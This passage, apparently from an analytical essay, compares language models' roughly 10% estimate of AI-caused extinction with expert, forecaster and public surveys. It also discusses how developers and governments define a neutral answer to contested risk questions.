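Longer reasoning similarly raised the upper end of the interval but barely changed the estimate. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. The models also mostly agreed about the cause. At their default settings, they named loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems in 10%, and malicious use in almost none.

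### Where the 10% might come from

In 18% of the valid answers, the explanation contained a word such as "survey", "poll", "expert" or "forecaster". Kauk concludes that the estimates are probably not independent judgments. The keyword count is crude, because an explanation can mention experts without relying on their figures, and the count misses answers that repeat a published figure without mentioning its source. But his conclusion is plausible, because the survey's results had been public for nearly three years when he asked the models.

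A model that only repeated the survey's headline result would answer 5%, but models also train on texts that give other figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports that researchers gave "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", although the question also covered disempowerment. It then lists individuals' estimates, including 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. A model could arrive at about 10% by blending a median of 5%, a mean of around 15% and a few well-known people's estimates, without assessing the risk.

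Companies also shape such answers after the initial training. Santurkar and colleagues mention Anthropic models from 2022 that denied that AI was an existential threat. Models' answers may now cluster around 10% partly because developers use similar methods to make them sound balanced. Kauk lists this as one possible explanation for why newer models' answers differ less from each other.

He also suggests that more capable models may be starting to draw on some knowledge of what they can do, which would give their higher estimates a better basis. His data can't establish this, and he notes that research has found models' knowledge of themselves unreliable. It would be informative to give a model all the versions of the ESPAI question. If the model, like the researchers, gave a higher figure for loss of control than for AI in general, it would probably be repeating the survey or making the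 same mistake. Either way, its estimate wouldn't deserve much weight as a judgment of its own.

Kauk used a single English prompt. It repeated the researchers' question word for word, but it also described four ways AI could cause the outcome, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that only appear to be under control. The researchers were given no such list. Naming loss of control seems to have raised the researchers' estimates, so the list may have raised the models'. But the prompt also allowed models to use as many decimal places as they needed, which may have encouraged smaller numbers. Repeating the test with the question alone would cost about another $35 and would show how much of the gap between 10% and 5% comes from the prompt.

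### The 10% beside each group's figure

In November 2026, the models estimated the chance that AI ever causes an extinction-level outcome. The table lists when each group answered and every way its question differed from the models' question in event or time limit.

| Group | Median | The models' 10% is | Difference in event | Difference in time limit | Date of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
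| Machine-learning researchers, general question | 5% | above, by a factor of 2 | none | none | October 2023 |
| Machine-learning researchers, loss-of-control question | 10% | level | only loss of control | none | October 2023 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 100-year question | 5% | above, by a factor of 2 | none | within 100 years | October 2023 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | above, by a factor of 26 | extinction only | by 2100 | 2022 |
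| XPT AI experts | 3% | above, by a factor of 3 | extinction only | by 2100 | 2022 |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 2% | above, by a factor of 5 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2100 | May–June 2026 |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | level | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2100 | May–June 2026 |
| Safety researchers, 2020 survey | 10% | level | "existential catastrophe" due to AI | none | 2020 |
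| Safety researchers, Bensinger's survey | 30% | below | drastic loss of future value because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | none | May 2021 |
| Guests at the Summit on Existential Security | 25% | below | any cause, and disempowerment need not be severe | before 2100 | February 2026 |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities | 15% | below | extinction only | by 2100 | June 2023 |
| US college graduates, answering in percent | 2% | above, by a factor of 5 | extinction only | by 2100 | about 2022 |
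| US college graduates, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | above, by a factor of 3 million | extinction only | by 2100 | about 2022 |
| US adults, Yahoo/YouGov | no probability (53% said "likely") | not comparable | AI will "destroy humanity" | none | October 2025 |

### Which verdicts survive the mismatches

Some comparisons are possible even when a group was asked about a narrower event than the models were, because a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. If the group gave the narrower event a probability above the models' 10%, the models are below the group. A lower number leaves the comparison unresolved, because the group's members might give the broader event a probability above or below 10%.

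The comparison with superforecasters is much weaker than it looks, because nobody asked them the ESPAI's question. A change of event and deadline could explain an increase by a factor of 26. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 but 30% for a broader set of very bad outcomes within a thousand years. Some of those outcomes were milder than the ESPAI's, so the 30% isn't their answer to its question, but superforecasters might answer either above or below 10%.

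A tester can compare models with the superforecasters directly by giving them the superforecasters' question. So far there is only informal evidence of how they would answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a demonstration by an AI software company, models discussed the chance of literal human extinction and settled on 10%. One of them, Kimi K2.5, came down from 25% after reading the others' arguments, which included appeals to expert surveys. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, the same model chose the band from 26% to 50% for a question about catastrophe from superintelligence. Models' answers evidently also depend on the event, so a tester can't assume they would give 10% for every question. If they did give 10% for extinction by 2100 in a proper test, their estimate would be far above that of the superforecasters in 2022.

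The comparison with machine-learning researchers is the cleanest in the table because the event and time limit match. The typical model's estimate is twice the researchers' 2023 median. But changing about 40 answers would have closed that gap, and the three-year difference in dates or the extra text in Kauk's prompt could also explain it. So the result isn't enough to conclude that models' estimates are higher than researchers' would be today.

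None of this explains the difference in spread. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers would have to fall by four fifths to match the models', and the surveys from 2016 to 2023 show no sign of such convergence. The prompt is not a plausible explanation either, because a list of causes might shift the models' answers but would hardly remove a disagreement as large as the researchers'.

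Models don't exaggerate the danger by safety researchers' standards, and they probably understate it. None of the three surveys of safety researchers had a median below the models' 10%. The 2020 survey, whose question is probably the closest to the models', had a median of exactly 10%, and the other two medians were much higher. For the summit's median to fall to 10% for AI alone, the typical guest would have to attribute more than half of the risk to other dangers, which is unlikely in a survey that was mostly about AI.

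The public's figures don support a verdict on the models, even though one of them passes the logical test. Rethink Priorities' median of 15% was for a narrower event than the models', so the models should be below the public. But college graduates gave medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million for that same narrower event, depending on the answer format, and that difference is far larger than any gap a tester would want to measure. The LEAP experts' figures don't support a verdict either, because the mass deaths they forecast and the models' extinction-level outcomes overlap, but neither includes the other.

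### Baselines in other audits

Other researchers have tested how models portray AI, mostly its benefits or its speed. Some chose a weak baseline or drew stronger conclusions than their baseline could support.

*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compares the answers of seven models and three groups of people on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. At the end of 2023, the models were asked 39 questions about matters such as excitement, trust and fear of misuse. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and people averaged 2.97. Even the least positive model scored higher than all three groups.

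The human baseline was 337 people recruited through two Serbian university networks and an online community of futurists, many of them aged 18 to 24. The result shows that these models were more positive about AGI than a few hundred mostly Serbian volunteers, and reporting it as a gap between AI and humanity would be a mistake. The result also predates nearly all the models in Kauk's study.

*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 models for the probability of AGI by the end of 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. The paper describes this result as closely aligned with the ESPAI, in which researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027. But those researchers were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, a harder standard than the models' definition of intelligence "comparable to human beings", and their forecast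 was for a date three years earlier.

Correcting the date alone could reverse the conclusion. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 16% for 2030. By that rough estimate, the typical model's forecast implied slower progress than the researchers' did, even on an easier definition. Davide and colleagues then adjusted the weights given to different models until the combined forecast was closer to the experts'. After that adjustment, agreement with the survey could no longer count as evidence that the models forecast well, because the weights had been chosen to produce it.

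Where official records exist, an audit can compare models' answers with them instead of with opinions. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had 11 models estimate salaries for about 2,000 jobs in US government records. They matched each AI job with a non-AI job in the same occupation, industry, state and year. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. When the researchers swapped only the job titles, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was under 3%. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programmes, relative to similar computing programmes, by about 28%.

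In another experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues asked models for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. The researchers report only how prominent AI is in the answers and rightly don't call this a bias, because there is no authoritative baseline for how often it ought to appear.

A model that exaggerates AI's importance could overestimate both the salaries and the chance of catastrophe, since a technology has to be powerful to do much good or much harm. The salary results therefore don't imply that models play down AI's dangers, and they could even have the same cause as Kauk's estimates.

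Tests of extinction estimates could include a comparison like the one with matched jobs. The models overestimated ordinary salaries too, and only the comparison showed how much of the error was specific to AI. A tester could likewise use the XPT's questions to ask models for the chance of extinction from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and compare each answer with the superforecasters'. If a model's answers are ten times the superforecasters' on all three, then by that standard it tends to overestimate unlikely disasters in general. Only a larger excess for AI would suggest that it treats AI differently.

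*Corporate Loyalty* uses other companies' models as its baseline, rather than records or human opinions. In the study, 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies, and another model scored how favourable each response was. A company's models count as biased towards it if they treat its scandals more gently than other companies' models do, after allowing for how gentle they are in general. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The results for Google, Meta and Alibaba were indistinguishable from zero.

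The same design could show whether Anthropic's models, for instance, describe the risks from Anthropic's own systems as smaller than the risks from a competitor's. It can't detect a slant that every company's models share, because if all seven companies' models played down the dangers of AI equally, each company would score zero.

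## What counts as neutral when experts disagree

Developers have to decide what a model should answer, while a tester can just measure how far its answer is from each group's. Most developers say they want their models to be neutral, but "neutral" can mean at least five things, and each produces a different reply when someone asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

| Rule | Sample answer |
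|---|---|
| Decline to take a view | "People disagree strongly about this, and I don't take a position on it. I can suggest some things to read if you'd like to make up your own mind." |
| Give each side equal space | "Some experts believe that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Others believe that these fears are speculative and distract from harms AI is already causing." |
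| Give space in proportion to informed opinion | "Most machine-learning researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, although many of them see a small but real chance of a disaster as bad as extinction. A minority think a bad outcome is more likely." |
| Report the range and name who holds what | "In 2023, the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, but answers ran from 0% to 100%. Other groups answered somewhat different questions: superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and guests at a 2026 summit on existential security gave 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by then." |
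| State a reasoned estimate with its uncertainty | "I'd put it at about 10%, though I could defend anything from 1% to 30%. Nobody knows how to control systems far more capable than people, but there may still be time to learn, and governments may slow things down if there isn't." |

A good rule should at least work on a settled question, such as whether humans are causing climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. A model that declines to take a view on this question withholds a well-established fact, and a model that gives both sides equal space makes the science look divided.

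The other three rules give sensible answers. Allocating space proportionally gives almost all of it to the view that humans are responsible. Reporting the range means saying that nearly all climate scientists agree. An estimate can be fairly precise. The IPCC's best estimate was that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C, while the planet had warmed by about 1.06°C.

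Declining to answer is easier to defend on AI extinction, because there is no established answer to withhold. But declining still withholds established facts about what people think. A user may also take it as a hint that the question is silly, or that the company would rather not discuss it.

### Equal space and false balance

The evidence against giving opposing views equal space comes largely from climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain all of it. The reporters' professional norm of fairness led them to misreport the state of the science.

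Experiments can show what readers came to believe, which counting articles can't. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found in *Neutralizing Misinformation through Inoculation* that coverage giving contrarians an equal voice with climate scientists lowered people's estimates of how many climate scientists agree.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, suggests that reporting how many experts hold each view isn't enough to prevent false balance. He showed participants how many experts took each position on a series of issues, and some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. The comments made people worse at distinguishing issues on which experts mostly agreed from issues on which they were divided, even though they could see the counts. This is a reason for a model not to follow survey figures on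 AI risk with one alarming quotation and one soothing one.

Experts have no consensus about AI extinction, but giving two sides equal space still misleads readers by implying that experts form two camps. Almost two thirds of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the typical researcher belongs to neither side in the sample answer.

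### Why proportional space stalls

Wikipedia's neutrality policy includes a rule, called due weight, against false balance. Articles should represent the significant views found in reliable sources "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in those sources, and a view that only a tiny minority holds may get no space. Editors should judge a view by how common it is in reliable sources, not by how common it is among the public or Wikipedia's editors.

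The policy works well for climate change because there is little serious dispute about which sources are reliable, but most of the dispute about AI extinction is over which sources to trust. Suppose a model has 100 words to divide between people who put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more and people who put it lower. If informed opinion means machine-learning researchers in 2023, the more worried group gets 47 words. If it means the guests at the Summit on Existential Security, that group gets at least 75, because three quarters of the guests answered 14% or more. Superforecasters didn't answer a comparable question, but their low estimates for extinction suggest that the worried group would get far fewer words if informed opinion meant theirs.

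Due weight can't be used to choose between these divisions because it starts from a list of reliable sources and a list of views, and probability estimates aren't already grouped into views. If the dividing line moved from 10% to 5%, the more worried researchers would go from a minority to at least half of the profession. Wikipedia's editors argue about such choices on public discussion pages, where anyone can read the reasons and object, but a model's developer can make them in private.

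### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't judge the technical arguments could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: how well the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified third parties think of them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. A model that relies on published estimates is in much the same position as Goldman's novice.

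For climate change, the tests mostly agree. Climate scientists have the numbers, the credentials and a track record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. They found that 14 were consistent with observed temperatures after accounting for differences between expected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

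The tests help less with AI. A novice can check whether each expert can answer the other's objections, but a quick answer may only show debating skill. A novice watching Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week project would have had little reason to favor either side, since each understood the other's case and neither changed its view much.

Machine-learning researchers are by far the largest group, but Goldman explains why counting experts can mislead. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his testimony. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if she would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

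A second expert's agreement is stronger evidence when she reached her view independently. Suppose two experts are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a novice starts out undecided. If the first expert says yes, the novice's odds for yes become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second expert independently says yes too, they rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she always repeats the first expert, they stay at 4 to 1. If she repeats him half the time and judges independently the other half, she will agree with him 90% of the time when he is right and 60% when he is wrong. Her agreement then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which brings the probability to 86%.

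Researchers who read the same papers form their views partly independently and partly by following others. So do safety researchers, whose field is smaller and more closely connected. It is therefore unclear how much it should matter that the 1,321 researchers outnumber the summit's 59 guests.

Credentials don't settle whose estimates to treat as neutral. Conference reviewers assess the quality of machine-learning research, and forecasting scores measure skill at short-range questions, but no institution certifies anyone as good at estimating the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters have the fewest conflicts of interest, because few of them earn a living from AI or from warning about it. Many machine-learning researchers depend on AI for their careers, and many safety researchers entered their field because they were already worried about AI.

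Goldman is most hopeful about track records, because some claims that only an expert can make today will be easy for anyone to check later. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can check an astronomer's prediction by looking at the sky that day. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did slightly better than superforecasters on questions about AI progress, but those results help little in judging who is right about extinction.

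Superforecasters do best on one test, AI experts have a slight lead on another, and machine-learning researchers are the most numerous, though that lead is hard to interpret. No group does well enough to be called simply "the experts". A model therefore has good reason to report the range of views and say which group holds which, so that readers can apply the tests themselves. The model still has to decide which groups to name, but leaving one out does less damage when the others are labeled, because a reader who sees "machine-learning researchers" rather than "experts" knows that superforecasters may think differently.

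### When equally good judges disagree

A model that gives its own estimate needs a way to determine how much other people's estimates should change its own. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Peers are people who seem equally likely to be right about a question before anyone knows their answers.

One answer is that peers who disagree should move their opinions towards each other. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so it would be odd for either to remain confident in their own answer. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a strong version of this view, that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

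This advice does not give a single figure for AI risk. At the end of Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the median estimate was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The mean of the two is about 10%, which happens to match the estimate models tend to give. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 1.7%. Both results lie between the two medians, so a model that moves towards both sides still has to choose a pooling rule, and that choice changes the answer by a factor of about six.

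Thomas Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who reasoned well must move as far as the person who reasoned badly, and both end up with an estimate the evidence doesn't support. A defender of equal weighting can reply that neither person knows who made the mistake. That seems right when two people disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, but it is less convincing when people have written down their arguments and others can examine them.

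The opposite answer is that a person who has weighed the evidence properly may keep her view even when a peer disagrees. Kelly argued for something close to this in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Elga objects that if she may conclude each time that the peer made the mistake, then after enough disagreements she will have a long list of his apparent errors. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without ever having checked an answer.

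Elga notes that in a dispute such as the one over abortion, the two sides also disagree about many related questions, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable. Disputes about AI risk are partly like this. Someone who thinks the sceptics are wrong about how quickly the world can change has a reason to discount their estimates of extinction risk, and the sceptics can discount hers for the same reason. His advice to treat peers equally therefore has the same problem as due weight, because people who disagree about the answer also disagree about whose judgment to trust.

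Only someone with a view of her own can hold to it when others disagree. Kauk doubts that the models' estimates are independent judgments, and if they mostly repeat published figures, a model that stays at 10% is repeating an average of other people's opinions. For now, it makes more sense for models to move their estimates towards those of others, provided that the others are people whose views are on record.

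A neutral model shouldn't move its estimate of AI risk towards the user's. If it treated each user as a peer, it would give a frightened user a higher number than a sceptical one, and both would think it had confirmed their view. Researchers have already collected several thousand opinions, and one more adds almost nothing. A new argument could reasonably change the estimate, but should then change it for every user.

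### What developers and governments require

Some developers publish rules on how their models should handle disputed questions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Being asked how likely human extinction is would probably be one of those situations.

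Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty requirement as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

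Under these rules, small differences in a user's wording matter. A user who asks "What probability do you put on human extinction from AI?" is asking for the model's own view, so an estimate with wide uncertainty seems right. A user who asks "What do experts think about extinction from AI?" is asking for a report of expert views. A user who asks "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" could mean either, and a model could reasonably report the range of expert views and then offer its own estimate.

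The Spec is clearer about decisions based on the estimate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model "substituting its own judgment" for people's, whether about one user's deeper wishes or about the direction society takes. A model may therefore help a user think through whether AI development should pause, but it shouldn't steer everyone towards a pause because it has decided that people would want one on reflection. This fits the view that the public is entitled to judge how much risk is acceptable.

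Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example on AI risk, with acceptable and unacceptable replies written out, would help. In the earlier February 2025 version, OpenAI put its guidance on objectivity under the heading "Seek the truth together". It also asked models to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, which is close to Wikipedia's rule and runs into the same problem.

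In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but says this doesn't excuse "false balance". Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear, and withhold its opinions mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous.

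By that standard, Claude should say plainly that humans are changing the climate and be more reticent about AI extinction, where the evidence is ambiguous. But the constitution also says Claude should be open about how confident it is. A Claude model could arguably follow the document either by declining to give a probability or by giving 10% with a wide range.

Anthropic also tests its models for political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides, and a model scores well if it helps equally with both requests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic also instructs Claude to "pass the Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

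A version of this test for AI risk might have a model write one essay arguing that the danger is serious and another arguing that people exaggerate it. The test would be useful because a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other is biased whatever the true risk is. But a high score wouldn't show that the model's own risk estimate is neutral, because a model could write two equally good essays and then tell every user that the risk is 0.1%, or 60%.

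The US government has rules for the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. One principle, truth-seeking, requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Another, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. In guidance from May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

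Information about extinction risk is both incomplete and contradictory, so answering only "10%" would seem to breach the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty along with the estimate would meet the requirement, as would reporting the range of estimates. It is harder to say whether an estimate could count as a partisan judgment. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were much more concerned. An official who disliked a model's estimate could now call it partisan, even if the model had given the same estimate before the two groups diverged.

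These rules all cover how a model should answer, but none specifies whose opinion is the standard. A developer can apply OpenAI's "objectively", Anthropic's "balanced" or the government's "reliable information" only if someone has already identified the people and sources that count. That is a safe assumption for climate change, but for the risk of human extinction from AI, the developer is left to choose those people and sources, which is the most important choice.

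### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. What counts as neutral is subjective, and training data, algorithms and users' behaviour all introduce bias. But they also argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still approximate it. They propose eight techniques for doing so at the level of a single response, everything one system produces, or all the AI models in use.

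Their argument is about politics, but it fits AI risk well. In a single response, each of the five rules involves a choice that somebody could dispute, including which groups to name. A developer can still avoid the worst options, such as calling one group "the experts" or giving a figure without its uncertainty. To assess the whole system, a tester can check whether the model gives worried and sceptical users the same estimate.

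The current situation looks worst across all models taken together. Their estimates cluster around 10%, so someone who consults several of them sees little of the disagreement among people. Kauk found that the odds given by models from Chinese developers were only 1.25 times as high as those given by American ones, a difference of about two percentage points for a model at 10%.

Making models differ on purpose would be an odd remedy, because some developers would have to train their models to give estimates they considered wrong. It would be simpler for every model to report the range of expert estimates. The models' answers would still be similar, but they would all convey the disagreement.

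### The developer's interest in the answer

The choice of baseline can change the verdict a great deal. The summit guests' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and although the questions differed, a developer could reasonably defend training a model towards either figure. A company could therefore pick the figure that suited its interests without saying anything false. If it wanted to avoid regulation, it could point to the superforecasters' records. If it wanted its technology to look powerful, or wanted rules that would burden its competitors, it could point to the safety researchers' years of study.

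The choice of rule can also serve a company's interests. A model that declines to take a view looks modest, and it spares the company a headline about its product predicting the end of the world. Because commercial pressure could push a model's estimate up or down, nobody can correct for it by assuming that the true figure is a little higher or a little lower than the estimate.

A developer can try to make its model balanced and still teach it the developer's own view of AI risk. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, apart from harms for which Anthropic would be responsible. But it also states that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so Claude learns the company's opinion of the risk along with the instruction to be balanced. Leaving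 the opinion out wouldn't be neutral either, since Anthropic gives the danger as a reason for much of what it asks of Claude.

Consulting the public is one way to share the decision. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", and it has asked people where they disagree with the latest Spec. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the Spec with people's preferences by having participants rank four replies to each prompt. One of its models then ranked the same replies according to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the model's ranking depends on which model interprets the Spec. OpenAI can learn from this exercise that people dislike a rule, but it still decides what to ask and what to change.

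A better safeguard would be for the developer to publish its baseline, with the exact question and date, before testing a new model. An outside evaluator could also report how the model compares with every other group. The developer could still choose a convenient baseline, but it couldn't switch to another after seeing the scores.

### When models change the opinions they are judged by

More than a billion people now use AI, and what models tell them may change what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI risk, where many people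 have no firm opinion and may be easier to influence.

Even a modest influence could distort comparisons over time. Suppose the public's median estimate is 15%, models answer 10%, and between one yearly survey and the next people move a fraction a of the way towards the models. After n years, the remaining gap is

gap = 5 × (1 − a)ⁿ percentage points

If people close a fifth of the remaining gap between their estimate and the models' each year, the gap after five years is 1.6 points and the public's median is 11.6%. A tester would then find the models much more representative of public opinion, even though the models' answers hadn't changed and nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

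The spread of answers would shrink too. If machine-learning researchers moved towards 10% at the same rate, the standard deviation would fall from 23 percentage points to about 7.5 in five years. This would look like an emerging consensus, and people would probably cite it as one. The real process would surely be messier, since some people distrust chatbots and may move the other way.

A model's opinions can also enter a survey directly, when respondents ask a chatbot for an answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the online workers they had hired to summarise texts used a language model. Fewer people may ask a chatbot for a number, since choosing one takes less effort than writing a summary. But someone with no idea how likely extinction is has an obvious reason to ask, and each respondent who does adds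 a model's opinion to the human baseline.

Future models may also train on reports, including Kauk's paper, that earlier models put the risk at 10%, and repeat the figure partly for that reason. Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates stay the same when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. This would show how much of the 10% figure comes from repeating published estimates, though only a developer could afford to run the test on a leading model.

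Measuring the effect on people would be cheaper. Survey organisers could have a random half of respondents discuss the question with a chatbot before giving their estimates and the other half do so afterwards. If the first group's estimates were closer together and closer to the chatbot's, the difference would show how far one conversation moves opinion, but not how far chatbots had already moved it before the survey began. The 2022 ESPAI and the XPT finished collecting answers before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots can have had little influence on those answers, but they are also among the most out-of-date available.
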